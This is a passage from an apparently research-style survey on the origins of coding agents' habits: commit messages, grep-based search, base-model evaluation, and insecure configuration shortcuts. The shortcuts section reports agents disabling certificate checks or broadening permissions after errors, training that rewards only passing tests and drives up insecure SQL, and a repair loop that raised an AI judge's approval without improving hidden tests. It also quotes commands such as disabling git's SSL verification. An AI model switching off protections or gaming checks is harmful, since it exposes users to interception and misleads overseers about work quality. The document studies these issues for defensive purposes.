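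In *AgentPack*, Zi, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected a separate set of 1.3 million merged changes by Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The median change had 70 added or removed lines and a description of 323 characters. In CommitPackFT, an older set of human commits, the medians were 4 lines and 43 characters. The change sizes are not directly comparable, because the human set includes only commits that touch a single file. The description lengths aren't either, because the Codex descriptions cover whole pull requests.

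In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories and compared agents with people in the same projects and period. They also counted human commits from before AI coding assistants existed.

| Author of the commit | Median words in message | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| People, 2020–21 | 7 | 16 |
| People, 2025–26 | 9 | 21 |
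| GitHub Copilot | 14 | 26 |
| Cursor | 36 | 41 |
| Google Jules | 56 | 36 |
| Devin | 60 | 47 |
| Claude Code | 65 | 60 |

The rows for Devin and Jules cover only 75 and 313 commits, while the row for Claude Code covers 141,034. Claude Code's changes are about three times the size of people's, a much smaller gap than *AgentPack* suggests, but its commit messages are still about seven times as long.

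This counts against the idea that agents learned to write commit messages by copying people's commits. A model that matched human git history would write messages of seven or eight words. Filters that drop short descriptions make the messages in training data somewhat longer than those on GitHub, but the median message in CommitPackFT, which went through such a filter, is still only 43 characters. Agents' long messages must come from somewhere else, such as pull-request descriptions, instructions in the system prompt, or training that rewards thorough explanations, but none of these studies shows which.

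Studies disagree on whether people or agents make more commits per pull request. *AIDev* (2026) counts 88,576 commits in the curated part, or about 2.6 per pull request. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) finds that people's pull requests have more commits than agents' and touch more files. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that Copilot's pull requests tend to have slightly more commits than people's. People and agents also get different tasks, so neither result shows that an agent has a habit of committing often or rarely.

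### What the harness adds to a commit

Some of what looks like an agent's git style comes from the product around the model, so co-author lines in commits shouldn't be counted as a habit of the model. Claude Code signs its commits with a line naming Claude as co-author, and users can change that text. Cursor has a setting that turns its signature off. Horikawa and colleagues note that Visual Studio Code, a widely used editor, changed its default for listing Copilot as co-author in three releases in a row.

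How a project merges pull requests also affects what its commits look like. Many projects "squash" a pull request when merging it, combining its commits into one larger commit whose message may follow a template. Horikawa and colleagues kept squashed commits in their data, so the sizes and lengths in the table could partly reflect project settings. They also trained a classifier to tell agents' commits from people's after removing the signatures. For Copilot, the classifier's score (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months as fewer of Copilot's commits carried its squash template, which had accounted for much of its apparent style.

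Agents can still be told apart after the obvious labels are removed. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) trained a classifier to identify the agent behind a pull request from 41 features. It reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.972. The most informative feature was the share of commit messages with more than one line, which had an importance of 67.5% for Codex. Ghaleb takes this to mean that Codex writes especially detailed messages, but the importance could be just as high if Codex wrote unusually few multi-line messages.

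In a follow-up, *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) removed signatures, tool names, links and vendor templates before classifying, which lowered the score by only 0.026. Nearly all the information came from the text of pull requests and commits, and almost none from the code. So agents differ in how they describe their work, even without the labels that products attach. But each agent in the data combines a model, a system prompt and a platform, and an instruction such as "explain why you made the change" would affect the text without leaving a label to remove. To measure how much the model contributes, a researcher would have to run one model in several harnesses with every instruction about commits removed.

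Models can also learn from commits that agents wrote. Agents wrote about 6% of the commits that Horikawa and colleagues collected for 2025–26, and Zi and colleagues fine-tuned models on agents' commits to improve the models' code editing. A future base model that writes 60-word commit messages may well have copied them from earlier agents' commits on GitHub.

### Why agents search with grep

Text search finds the lines that contain a given string or pattern. The main alternative is semantic search, which converts pieces of code and the query into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and returns the code whose vectors are closest to the query's. Semantic search requires building an index of the repository first.

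Most commercial coding agents search with `grep` or the similar but faster `rg`. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) attributes this to text search being simple, working in any programming language and tolerating incomplete code. These are reasons for engineers to choose text search when they design a harness. If the harness has no semantic search tool, the agent has to use text search. The same is true during training. *CodeGrep* (2026) describes a search agent trained with GRPO whose only tools were `grep`, a tool for matching file names and a tool for reading files.

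Whether text search works better than vector or semantic search depends on the query. *Better Call Grep* (2026) tested search commands written by a language model to find context for code completion. The commands located the definitions of functions and variables more accurately than vector search, in under 0.02 seconds on average. On questions about how a repository works, Aktas (2026), in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, found that an agent with semantic search answered 65.2% correctly. An agent that delegated searches to a second agent using `grep` answered 46.2% correctly and cost more than twice as much per correct answer. The setups also differed in that the second agent returned only a condensed result, so the main agent may have missed details.

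*Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) helps reconcile these results. Its benchmark compares vector search with BM25, a standard method that ranks files by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Vector search's lead shrinks once BM25 is properly tuned, and disappears when a language model first adds words to the query that are likely to occur in the code. A question about "logging in" doesn't match a function called `authenticate_user`, but a model trained on a lot of code can predict that name.

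How common `grep` is in pretraining data and how well it works are therefore not fully separate explanations of why models use it. Pretraining contains many `grep` commands that a model could copy. It also teaches the model how programmers name things, which makes `grep` work better for a model than for a newcomer to the codebase. Reinforcement learning could then reward a choice that succeeds because of pretraining.

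An experiment could still partly separate the two explanations. It would give an agent both `grep` and semantic search, and mix tasks that mention exact function names with tasks that describe behaviour in everyday words. An agent that had learned from success should use semantic search more on the descriptive tasks, at least where its guesses at function names fail, while one that had copied the most common command would use `grep` on both.

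## Insecure configuration shortcuts from programming question-and-answer sites

An insecure configuration shortcut is a setting that removes an error by removing a protection. Examples include switching off certificate checks, making files writable by every user (`chmod 777`), running a container as the root user, and writing a password into a source file. Using such a shortcut can be a tool-use habit, because a safer fix would often also let the agent finish the task.

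One explanation is that agents inherited these shortcuts from programmers. The argument has four premises:

1. Accepted answers on sites such as Stack Overflow recommend these settings.
2. Models trained on those answers reproduce them.
3. Agents run into the same error messages and apply the same fix.
4. A reward for passing tests doesn't penalise the fix, so the habit survives reinforcement learning.

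### From an error message to a shortcut

Suppose an agent has to clone a repository from a company's internal server, `git.example.com`, and git stops with the message `SSL certificate problem: unable to get local issuer certificate`. A certificate lets a program check that it has reached the right server. Git can't make that check here because the company signs its own certificates and the agent's machine doesn't have the root certificate needed to verify them.

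The shortcut `git config --global http.sslVerify false` makes the clone work, but git no longer checks the identity of any server, and the setting stays in place after the task ends. Anyone who can intercept the connection could send the machine altered code.

The safe fix is to get the root certificate from the company's administrators and tell git to use it for this one server, with `git config --global http.https://git.example.com/.sslCAInfo /etc/ssl/company-ca.pem`. The clone also works this way, so a test that only checks whether the files arrived gives both fixes the same score. If the agent can't get the certificate, the safe choice is to stop and ask the user. But if training rewards only a finished clone, the agent earns nothing for stopping and can earn a reward only by taking the shortcut.

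### Insecure answers and how they spread

Most of the evidence on insecure answers predates coding agents. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), by Felix Fischer and colleagues, searched 1,305,820 Android apps for 1,161 insecure snippets posted on Stack Overflow. It found security-related snippets from the site in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps, or about 15% of all the apps, had at least one insecure snippet. *A UK Case Study on Cybersecurity Education and Accreditation* (2019) adds two caveats. Fischer and colleagues labelled a snippet insecure only if they could demonstrate that it was, which lowers the figure, but the figure may also include apps that used an insecure snippet in a way that exposed nothing.

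The University of Maryland project page for *You Get Where You're Looking For* (Acar and colleagues, 2016) reports that developers using Stack Overflow did worse on security tasks than those using the official Android documentation.

Votes and search engines don't reliably filter out insecure answers. Help Net Security's *Secure coding in Java* describes a Virginia Tech study of hundreds of posts in which some of the most upvoted answers were insecure. Correct fixes got less attention because the people who posted them had lower reputation scores. Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) found that insecure cryptographic examples from Stack Overflow reach Google's top results and attract more clicks than secure ones.

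Visible answers sometimes recommend insecure code. But these studies cover Android and Java programming, and none counts how often an accepted answer to a certificate or permission error recommends switching off the protection. The problems they describe also overlap only partly with agents' shortcuts. The Android problems include faulty certificate checks and requests for unneeded permissions, but also misuse of cryptographic functions, which isn't a way of silencing an error.

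The copying also complicates the argument that models inherit these shortcuts from question-and-answer sites, because a model can learn them from published projects that contain pasted answers, without training on Stack Overflow itself. Stack Overflow supplied only about 1% of StarCoder2's training tokens.

### Insecure code from models

In the classic early study *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues tested the original autocomplete version of GitHub Copilot on 89 scenarios. They found about 40% of the generated code vulnerable, according to *GenSIaC* (2025).

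Models already produce vulnerable code before instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) reports this for every pretrained model it tested and attributes it to unsafe code in the pretraining data. The attribution is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it by removing that code.

The paper does test adding secure examples, with a method called SafeCoder. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, had a security score of 69.9 after ordinary instruction tuning and 90.9 with SafeCoder, according to the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). With only an older and narrower set of secure examples, it scored 69.2 and did badly on the kinds of flaw that set left out. The model seems to have learned secure coding one kind of flaw at a time, as we'd expect if it was copying. But the improvement from adding secure examples doesn't prove that the original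 training data caused the problem.

Current agents are much better at writing working code than secure code. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran several models on SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 Python tasks in real repositories with separate tests for function and security. Averaged over three harnesses, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed the functional tests on 81.9% of tasks and the security tests on 20.8%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 68.8% and 20.3%. These tests cover many kinds of vulnerability, so they don't show how often an agent knowingly switched a protection off.

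Infrastructure code is closer to the shortcuts in question. Its files describe servers, storage and access rules that a program then sets up, so an insecure setting takes effect on deployment. In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) had 12 model configurations write such files for 100 scenarios, then ran three security scanners on the results and on 634 files written by people. Small files get more scanner findings per declared resource, such as a storage bucket, so Shaw compared files of similar size. Every configuration had between 3.21 and 3.87 times as many findings per resource as the human files.

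That headline result is hard to interpret because 52 of the 100 prompts specify something insecure, such as an open SSH port, and a model that opens the port is following instructions. Without those prompts, every configuration still had at least 2.4 times the human rate. Only 15 prompts leave security out altogether, and the estimate for them is 4.0 or 2.5 times the human rate, depending on who classifies the prompts. Shaw concludes that the benchmark can't isolate what models do by default.

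Even so, a model that matched the habits in those human files would score about 1. The files come from three public repositories of production-style and reference infrastructure, which are probably more careful than the average answer or tutorial, so models could be copying the less careful material. Forum answers usually contain short files, and the gap is largest in files with a single resource (4.9 times) and smallest in files with 20 or more (1.4 times, which could be chance). However, Shaw links the pattern to models writing more configuration than people do on simple tasks, which gives the scanners more to flag. Scanners can also flag a file for lacking a safeguard that was never added, which is different from removing one to get past an error.

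### What agents do when they meet an error

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) directly tested how agents respond to errors. They gave agents simple jobs, such as summarising a file or analysing data at a web address, and made the jobs fail with harmless errors: a missing file, a denied permission or a page that doesn't exist. A language model then searched the trajectories for unsafe behaviour, and the researchers checked samples by hand. Of 2,000 runs with errors, 1,297 contained at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity.

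Most of that behaviour was snooping or contacting strangers, but two categories match the shortcuts. In 912 runs with errors, GPT-5 weakened the security of a connection 95 times, for example by using `curl -k`, which skips the certificate check, or by falling back to an unencrypted address. It changed access controls 13 times, all in the 144 runs where it lacked permission to read a file. The errors prompted the unsafe behaviour overall, since 406 successful runs without errors contained only one medium-severity behaviour and no high-severity ones.

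But the fixes often didn't fit the error. In 70 of the 95 cases, the agent had received a 404, which means the page doesn't exist, so changing certificate checks couldn't help. (The experiment routed web traffic through an intercepting proxy, which can itself cause certificate errors, so some agents may also have encountered one.) An agent that had learned to pair each error message with its usual fix shouldn't do this often. The behavior looks more like an agent trying every fix it knows for failed downloads.

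The harness also made a large difference. GPT-5 weakened connection security 51 times in a harness called Claw Code and 5 times in Codex, over the same number of runs. Its pretraining was identical in both, so the harness determined how often GPT-5 acted on whatever it had copied from the web. Across OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, the behaviour became more common with each more capable model. Old forum answers don't explain that rise on their own, and Jha and colleagues suggest that training on coding and security tasks may have contributed.

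Agents' work in real projects looks less alarming. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, collected 349,156 pull requests that changed infrastructure code. An estimated 9.8% of those by people broadened someone's permissions, compared with 9.5% of those that openly came from agents and 14.2% of those that developers opened under their own names but whose commits contained traces of an agent. Neither agent figure differs reliably from the human one. Broadening permissions is often the purpose of a change, so these figures include plenty of legitimate work, and people may have corrected the agents' work before submitting it. Still, if agents routinely fixed permission errors by granting everything, the gap should have been larger.

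### Training that rewards only working code

In the best available experiment, models wrote less secure code after training with a reward that ignored security. Such a reward should leave an insecure habit roughly unchanged, for reasons a later section covers. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight coding model, with a reward based only on functional tests. Before and after training, they measured security with a program that traces whether unchecked user input can reach a sensitive operation.

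One of their benchmarks, SafeSQL, consists of database tasks. The insecure solution pastes the user's input into the query text, which lets an attacker add commands. The secure solution passes the input separately, as a parameter. The other benchmark, SecCodePLT+, covers a wider range of flaws.

| Benchmark and model size | Passes functional tests, before → after | No flaw detected, before → after | Both, before → after |
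|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSQL, 0.5 billion parameters | 41% → 78% | 54% → 5% | 20% → 2% |
| SafeSQL, 3 billion | 60% → 86% | 46% → 8% | 27% → 6% |
| SafeSQL, 7 billion | 65% → 87% | 88% → 6% | 59% → 4% |
| SecCodePLT+, 0.5 billion | 13% → 73% | 36% → 14% | 4% → 9% |
| SecCodePLT+, 3 billion | 28% → 77% | 34% → 28% | 11% → 21% |
| SecCodePLT+, 7 billion | 30% → 78% | 39% → 35% | 11% → 29% |

The largest model started with a secure habit on SafeSQL and lost it. At the start, 59% of its programs were both correct and secure, so the habit wasn't just a result of writing programs too broken to be dangerous. The model may have lost it because pasting the input into the query is an easier way to get the right rows. All three model sizes shifted the same way, which makes an accident of training less likely, though Yao and colleagues report only one result per setting.

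This supports the premise that a reward for passing tests doesn't penalise insecure code, but it weakens the case that models inherit insecure habits from pretraining. Reinforcement learning raised the share of insecure queries in the 7-billion-parameter model's output from 12% to 94%. Copying from Stack Overflow may explain the original 12%, but someone who saw only the finished model might blame the site for all the insecure queries. The effect was milder on SecCodePLT+, where security fell slightly in the two larger models while the share of programs that were both working and secure rose. The models are small by current standards, and both benchmarks test for flaws in code rather than in configuration settings.

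The choice of tasks also matters. In *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a small pilot on contest-style problems, every program was already free of security findings, so there was no insecure code to penalize. Contest problems rarely involve a server or a password, but agent tasks do, and some accept insecure setups. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes a benchmark task, setting up a web server for git, whose official solution runs an SSH service as root, so an agent trained on the task would earn full reward for doing the same.

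Developers can also reward security. When Yao and colleagues combined the functional tests with their flaw detector, the 7-billion-parameter model produced no detectable flaws on SafeSQL and still passed the functional tests 86% of the time. But the detector has to be reliable. When Le and colleagues had a model repair its code until a language-model judge approved it, the judge's approval rate rose by 16 points, but the score on hidden tests didn't change.

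### Other places to learn the same shortcuts

The strongest objection is that models could learn all of these shortcuts without Stack Overflow. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that generated container and deployment files often reproduce common practice in public repositories instead of hardened settings, and *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) notes that human-written infrastructure code frequently has security problems too. Official quick-start guides also tend to use the simplest setup that runs. A Docker container runs as root unless somebody specifies another user, so an agent can produce that shortcut by omitting the setting.

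An agent could also find a shortcut by trial and error. The help text for `curl` lists `-k`, and older versions suggested it in the certificate error message. An agent that tries options until the download works will eventually try `-k`, and outcome-only training would then reinforce it.

This objection seems right about Stack Overflow. It weakens the broader claim that agents copy shortcuts from people less, because people also write repositories and guides. Trial and error remains a plausible alternative explanation, and the SafeSQL result shows how much reward can increase the frequency of an insecure choice that a model already makes occasionally.

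### Training with and without question-and-answer data

To test whether answers that switch off a protection cause the habit, a researcher could train three copies of a model on data that differs only in its question-and-answer content. The first copy would get all of that content, the second none, and the third everything except those answers. The third copy is necessary because the second might avoid `http.sslVerify false` only because it lacks the skill to fix git errors. The researcher would then test all three in the same harness on certificate and permission errors, with a safe fix available each time. If the third copy took the shortcut as often as the first, those answers were not needed to produce the habit. Repeating the comparison after identical reinforcement learning would show whether any difference lasts.

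No published study appears to have tested what happens when insecure examples are removed from the training data. The closest is *SecPI* (2026), which fine-tuned models on three sets of tasks: security-critical programming, ordinary programming and contest problems. Training on contest problems led to less secure and less functional code than training on the security-critical tasks, so the source of the data matters. But the solutions in all three sets came from prompts that asked for secure code, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of removing insecure examples.

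## Testing base models for tool-use habits before agent training

The most direct way to find out whether a habit exists before reinforcement learning is to give agent tasks to a base model and watch what it does. But a model must be able to operate a harness before it can show any preference within it.

### Why base models fail in ordinary harnesses

An ordinary harness is designed for a model that follows instructions. It separates the turns with special chat markers and requires each tool call to be in an exact format, often JSON. A base model has only learned to continue text. Given a bug report, it might write a maintainer's reply or a second bug report, since both often follow bug reports on the web, and the harness can't run either.

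*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) tested six base models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked issues from real repositories, giving them only the task statement. Five solved no tasks, including the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose finished version solves 80.6%. The sixth, Qwen3.5-35B, solved 20.2%.

The zeros are very weak evidence about habits, because the test can't measure whether a model prefers `grep` or `find` if the model can't write a call the harness accepts. Researchers could fine-tune each base model on agent trajectories first, but those trajectories might supply the habits the test is meant to measure.

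### How ASAP works

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid fine-tuning in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*. Their method, Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation (ASAP), adapts the harness instead of the model, so that the model can work on a task by continuing a document.

1. The harness writes the session as a log in Markdown and XML, two common ways of marking up text. Each step has a heading, "Thinking", with free text below it. Then come a shell command between tags labelled `bash` and the command's output between tags labelled `observation`. There is no system prompt and no chat template.
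2. The log opens with the first three steps of another model's attempt at the same task. These steps come from instruction-tuned models (Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.2 or MiniMax M2.7). They may show the repository's folders or open a relevant file, but the researchers checked that they don't give away the fix. All base models get the same prefix for a given task.
3. The harness writes the next heading and the base model continues from there. Once the model closes the command's tag, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the log and lets the model continue, for up to 30 steps.
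4. If the model submits its work before making an effective edit, the harness rejects the submission once, with a hint that it should edit at least one source file. If the model repeats an action without making progress, the harness suggests once that it try something else. A second failure of the same kind ends the attempt.

The log format mattered more than anything else the researchers varied. On 100 tasks with three attempts each, Qwen3.5-35B solved 33.00% with Markdown and XML but only 4.33% when the whole log was in JSON. MiMo-V2.5, a base model from Xiaomi, dropped from 42.00% to 14.67%. Qin and colleagues suggest that the mixed format resembles the structured text and shell logs in pretraining data, which is plausible but untested. Since format alone can change a model's score this much, it may also explain some of the zeros that Yu and colleagues found.

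### Results for six base models

The percentages in the table are each model's first-attempt success rates, averaged over eight runs of every task. OpenHands is another open-source harness for coding agents. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a set of command-line tasks, and BrowseComp-Plus is a set of research questions that an agent answers by searching.

| Base model | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | BrowseComp-Plus | Tasks solved in all eight runs (SWE-agent) |
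|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B | 7.12% | 4.67% | 12.50% | 14.64% | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.38% | 4.00% | 13.76% | 17.36% | 0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 15.97% | 19.73% | 16.01% | 23.34% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85% | 32.95% | 19.80% | 20.53% | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.23% | 39.23% | 26.69% | 26.31% | 67 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.70% | 37.52% | 25.84% | 29.44% | 82 |

These results show that base models can be tested end to end, at least with this much help from the harness. A year earlier, an overlapping team wrote in a paper on indirect tests that such testing was "not feasible".

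The last column shows how often a model solves the same task in all eight runs, which helps separate reliable success from luck. Qwen3-30B solved 24.20% of the SWE-bench tasks at least once in eight runs, but none in all eight. MiMo-V2.5 solved 82 in all eight. If MiMo had the same 37.7% chance of solving each of the 500 tasks, it would be expected to solve only about 0.2 tasks in all eight runs (500 × 0.377⁸). So MiMo solves some tasks almost every time and many others almost never.

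How reliably a model solves a task doesn't show whether it has a habit, because it could succeed eight times in eight different ways or fail eight times by the same routine. It could also succeed by remembering the answer, since SWE-bench tasks come from public repositories whose fixes may be in the pretraining data. Qin and colleagues checked 24,000 trajectories for attempts to look up answers online and flagged only 0.07% as possible attempts, but that check can't detect remembered answers.

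The trajectories reveal more about habits than the scores do. The base versions of Qwen3.5-35B and MiMo-V2.5 actively tested their work in 85.90% and 76.80% of their attempts, respectively, without a system prompt telling them to. These rates are high for models that have had no reinforcement learning of their own. A later section compares them with the rates of the finished models.

The two models also worked differently. On the 100-task sample, Qwen was quicker to edit, and 24.3% of its attempts ended without a patch, against 33.7% for MiMo. But only 43.6% of Qwen's patches were correct, against 63.3% of MiMo's, and Qwen's failed patches were larger. MiMo often kept exploring, sometimes in circles, and never made an edit. These look like differences in working style that existed before any agent training, although a difference in skill could produce some of the same numbers, because a model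 that is worse at locating bugs will explore for longer.

### One model at five stages of pretraining

Qin and colleagues also tested nine checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, of an internal model with 30 billion parameters. Its pretraining had five stages. The first used general data. The second used a higher-quality mix with question-and-answer and instruction-following data, but no agent trajectories. The last three included trajectory-like data.

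From the end of the first stage to the end of the second, the model mainly learned to operate the harness. The share of turns the harness could parse rose from 88.81% to 99.41%, and valid tool calls rose from 79.78% to 97.06%. But the model was still a poor agent. Only 36.33% of its attempts produced a patch that could be applied to the code, and 10.15% solved the task.

By the end of the third stage, the model solved 27.30% of tasks. It made edits without being told to in 42.86% of its attempts and actively tested in 65.64%, both up from the previous stage. It produced an applicable patch in 63.88% of attempts and got stuck in repetitive command loops much less often. Since nearly all of its tool calls were already valid before this stage, better formatting can't explain much of the improvement.

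(It is odd that more attempts ended with a patch than contained an edit of the model's own accord. Some of the patches may contain only new scripts instead of changes to source files. Others may come from attempts in which the model edited only after the harness's hint, in which case the hint produced part of the editing.)

The trajectory data may have created these tool-use habits, but the third stage also lengthened the training context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Long agent sessions don't fit into 8,000 tokens, so the researchers had to mathematically adjust how the second-stage model represents position and test it beyond its training length. A model that can't reliably use what it read ten steps earlier will also edit and test less, regardless of what it has learned about how agents work.

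The later stages extended the context to 128,000 and then 256,000 tokens, but success rose only to 29.95% and then 30.65%. This is weak evidence that context length didn't cause the third stage's gain, since the step from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens could have mattered more than the later ones. To separate the effect of length from that of the trajectories, the researchers would need to train a second copy of the model with long ordinary documents in place of the trajectories in the third stage. The section on mid-training covers other evidence on trajectory data.

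### Multiple-choice and likelihood probes

Most developers test base models indirectly, without letting them act. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) turns successful trajectories into questions that a base model can answer after seeing a few examples. Some are multiple-choice, such as picking the best next plan for fixing an issue. For others, the model must write the next shell command, and its answer is correct only if it exactly matches the command in the original trajectory.

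These command questions come close to measuring a habit because they test how often a base model would write exactly the command the recorded agent wrote. On issue-fixing tasks, Kimi K2 matched 30.29% of the commands and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B matched 17.84%. A model gets no credit for writing `rg` where the agent wrote `grep`, or for putting the same options in a different order. GLM-4.5 scored 0.00% while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 26.97%, so the zero is more likely due to a formatting problem than to a complete lack of shared commands.

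Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 of the multiple-choice questions and judged 43.2% invalid, because the designated answer was wrong or wasn't the only right one. They judged 90.5% of the questions on handling setup errors invalid. One planning question had two options with identical text, only one of which counted as correct. These flaws make the small APTBench differences in the earlier experiment with invented repository histories even harder to interpret.

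Even so, ten base models ranked in nearly the same order on APTBench's software questions, by average score, as their finished versions did on SWE-bench Verified. The rank correlation (where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation) was 0.879. For the issue-fixing command questions alone, it was only 0.232. That figure is rough because it comes from ten models, but it fits the earlier finding that agents with similar solve rates often work in different ways. Choosing the same command as another agent may have little to do with solving the task.

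Likelihood probes don't ask the model to produce anything. They measure the probability it gives to a text that already exists, usually as bits per byte:

bits per byte = −(1/*B*) × Σ log₂ *p*(token | preceding text)

Here *B* is the length of the text in bytes, and the sum runs over its tokens. If a model gives the 21-byte command `grep -rn parse_date .` a probability of 1/8, the total is 3 bits, or about 0.14 bits per byte. A lower value means the text is more predictable to the model. Dividing by bytes makes the values comparable between models that split text into tokens differently.

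Cursor's research team used a measure of this kind when choosing a base model for its coding agent (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). The team scored each candidate on Cursor's private code, which the models can't have memorised, and also tested coding knowledge and the ability to keep track of edits. In a separate experiment, it applied the same SFT and reinforcement learning to three versions of a smaller model that had been trained on different amounts of code. The versions with lower loss after SFT got higher reward in reinforcement learning.

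A codebase contains finished files, though, and almost no record of anyone searching or testing, so a model can predict them very well without having any tool-use habits. Cursor's team left agent benchmarks out of the comparison, reasoning that agentic abilities can change drastically during reinforcement learning. If that is right, a base model's behavior in a harness may be a poor guide to how the finished agent will behave.

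Other developers measure the likelihood a base model assigns to trajectories instead of code. DeepSeek has tried this too, according to Qin, Huang and colleagues, who cite DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Yu and colleagues refined the idea by replaying strong agents' successful trajectories, running the tests after every code change, and finding the first step at which the tests passed. They then measured the probability each base model assigned to the action at that step. This ranked the ten models in almost the same order as their finished versions rank on SWE-bench Verified, with a correlation of 0.964, compared with 0.915 when they scored every step.

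They ignore the other steps because agreement with those mainly measures imitation of the agent that wrote the trajectory. That imitation is noise when predicting success, but it is what a study of habits needs to measure. A researcher could stop a session at a point where `grep` and `find` would both work and compare the probabilities that a base model gives to each. None of these studies reports such a comparison.

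In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) used a model's answers to 100 ordinary, non-agentic questions to predict its scores on four agent benchmarks, with an average error of 3.80 percentage points. So a probe that involves no tool use can forecast very well which model will make a good agent, yet give no information about how that agent will work.

### Whether the prefix supplies the habit

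ASAP measures a base model's actual behaviour, but only after showing it three steps by a trained agent. If that agent began by listing the folders and searching with `grep`, the base model may keep using `grep` because it is already in the log, and base models are very good at copying patterns from earlier in a document. Standard ASAP also can't measure how a base model opens a session, because the trained agent writes the opening.

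A long enough prefix can get work out of models that otherwise produce none. Yu and colleagues let base models take over a recorded session just before the step that fixed the bug. The base version of Nemotron 3 Super, which had solved nothing from the task statement alone, now solved 34.6% of the cases within 32 tries. (These cases came from a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, so the two figures are only loosely comparable.)

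Qin, Huang and colleagues tested the effect of their much shorter prefix on 100 tasks, with three attempts at each:

| Steps in the prefix | Qwen3.5-35B, first-attempt success | MiMo-V2.5, first-attempt success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.00% | 28.00% |
| 1 | 27.67% | 32.00% |
| 3 | 33.00% | 42.00% |

Without any example steps, the models kept 73% and 67% of their success rates. The result for Qwen is close to the 20.2% that Yu and colleagues measured without a prefix. When the researchers replaced the standard prefixes with ones written by GLM-5.3-Flash, no success rate changed by more than 3 points.

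Both experiments are good evidence against the worry that the prefix accounts for the model's success, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't account for the model's habits, because they report only success rates. A model could solve 24% of the tasks without a prefix and still run tests half as often as it did with one. The replacement prefixes also came from an instruction-tuned agent, which may well open a session the same way as the others, so swapping them doesn't show what the model does after a prefix with different tool use. A better test would give one base model two sets of prefixes, identical except that one searches with `grep` and the other with `find`, and count how often the model then uses each command.

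The contrast between Qwen and MiMo is more convincing because both models continued from the same prefixes in the same harness. The prefixes alone can't explain why one model edited early and the other kept exploring, though they might explain what the two had in common, including the testing.

### Whether a base model is free of agent training

Base models may already have trained on agent trajectories, as the internal model in the checkpoint study did from its third stage on. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) put a small base model through a stage of "agentic pre-training" and tracked its progress with APTBench. So a habit found in such a model may be one that an older agent learned through reward.

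Several results suggest this has happened to some of the models in the table. Yu and colleagues attribute Qwen3.5-35B's lone success without a prefix to familiarity with the format of agent sessions rather than to better coding. All three Nemotron base models in that experiment scored zero, and Singhal and colleagues had found almost no agent records in Nemotron's pretraining corpus.

Qin, Huang and colleagues also gave four of their base models the same SFT on 70,000 examples. The two weakest, Gemma4-26B and Qwen3-30B, gained about 12 points in first-attempt success on SWE-bench Verified. The two Qwen3.5 models gained only about 3, as we'd expect if they had already learned most of what was in the examples. The smaller gain could also mean that the examples were too few or too easy to improve a strong model. Another caveat is that the base models had the help of ASAP's prefix.

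The internal model's second-stage checkpoint is the best reply to this objection. Its developers had added instruction data but no agent trajectories, and it still made valid tool calls 97.06% of the time and solved about one task in ten. The web pages in its training data may have included some agent logs, but probably not many. So a model can learn from ordinary text and instructions to operate a shell and repair some bugs when given three steps to imitate.

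Those three steps are the remaining problem, because the researchers tested the second-stage checkpoint only with the prefix. They removed the prefix only for Qwen3.5-35B and MiMo-V2.5, two recent models that may have been trained on many agent logs. Nobody has yet reported how a model trained without agent data behaves when it has to start the session without the prefix.

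## Recordings of people using computers and search engines

Screen recordings capture the searches, mistakes and undone edits that repositories leave out, so training on them is the most direct way for a model to copy how people work. But they are expensive to collect, and developers edit them heavily before training, so some habits in the data come from the editing rather than the people recorded.

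### How behavioural cloning works

Behavioural cloning trains a model to predict a person's next action from what was on the screen at the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, write the probability that the model learns as

*P*(*a*ᵢ | *I*, *s*₀, *a*₀, …, *s*ᵢ)

where *I* is the instruction, each *s* is a state of the screen and each *a* is an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. This is SFT with a person in place of the teacher model.

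Someone turning on dark mode in an editor might click a gear icon, open the wrong menu, close it, and then find the setting. Each click becomes a training example, with a screenshot as the input and the click as the output. A written tutorial would mention only the gear icon and the setting, because its author has no reason to describe the wrong menu.

As in pretraining, the best possible predictor matches the frequencies in its data, so a model that imitated these recordings perfectly would use a keyboard shortcut only as often as the people in them did.

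### WebGPT and search habits

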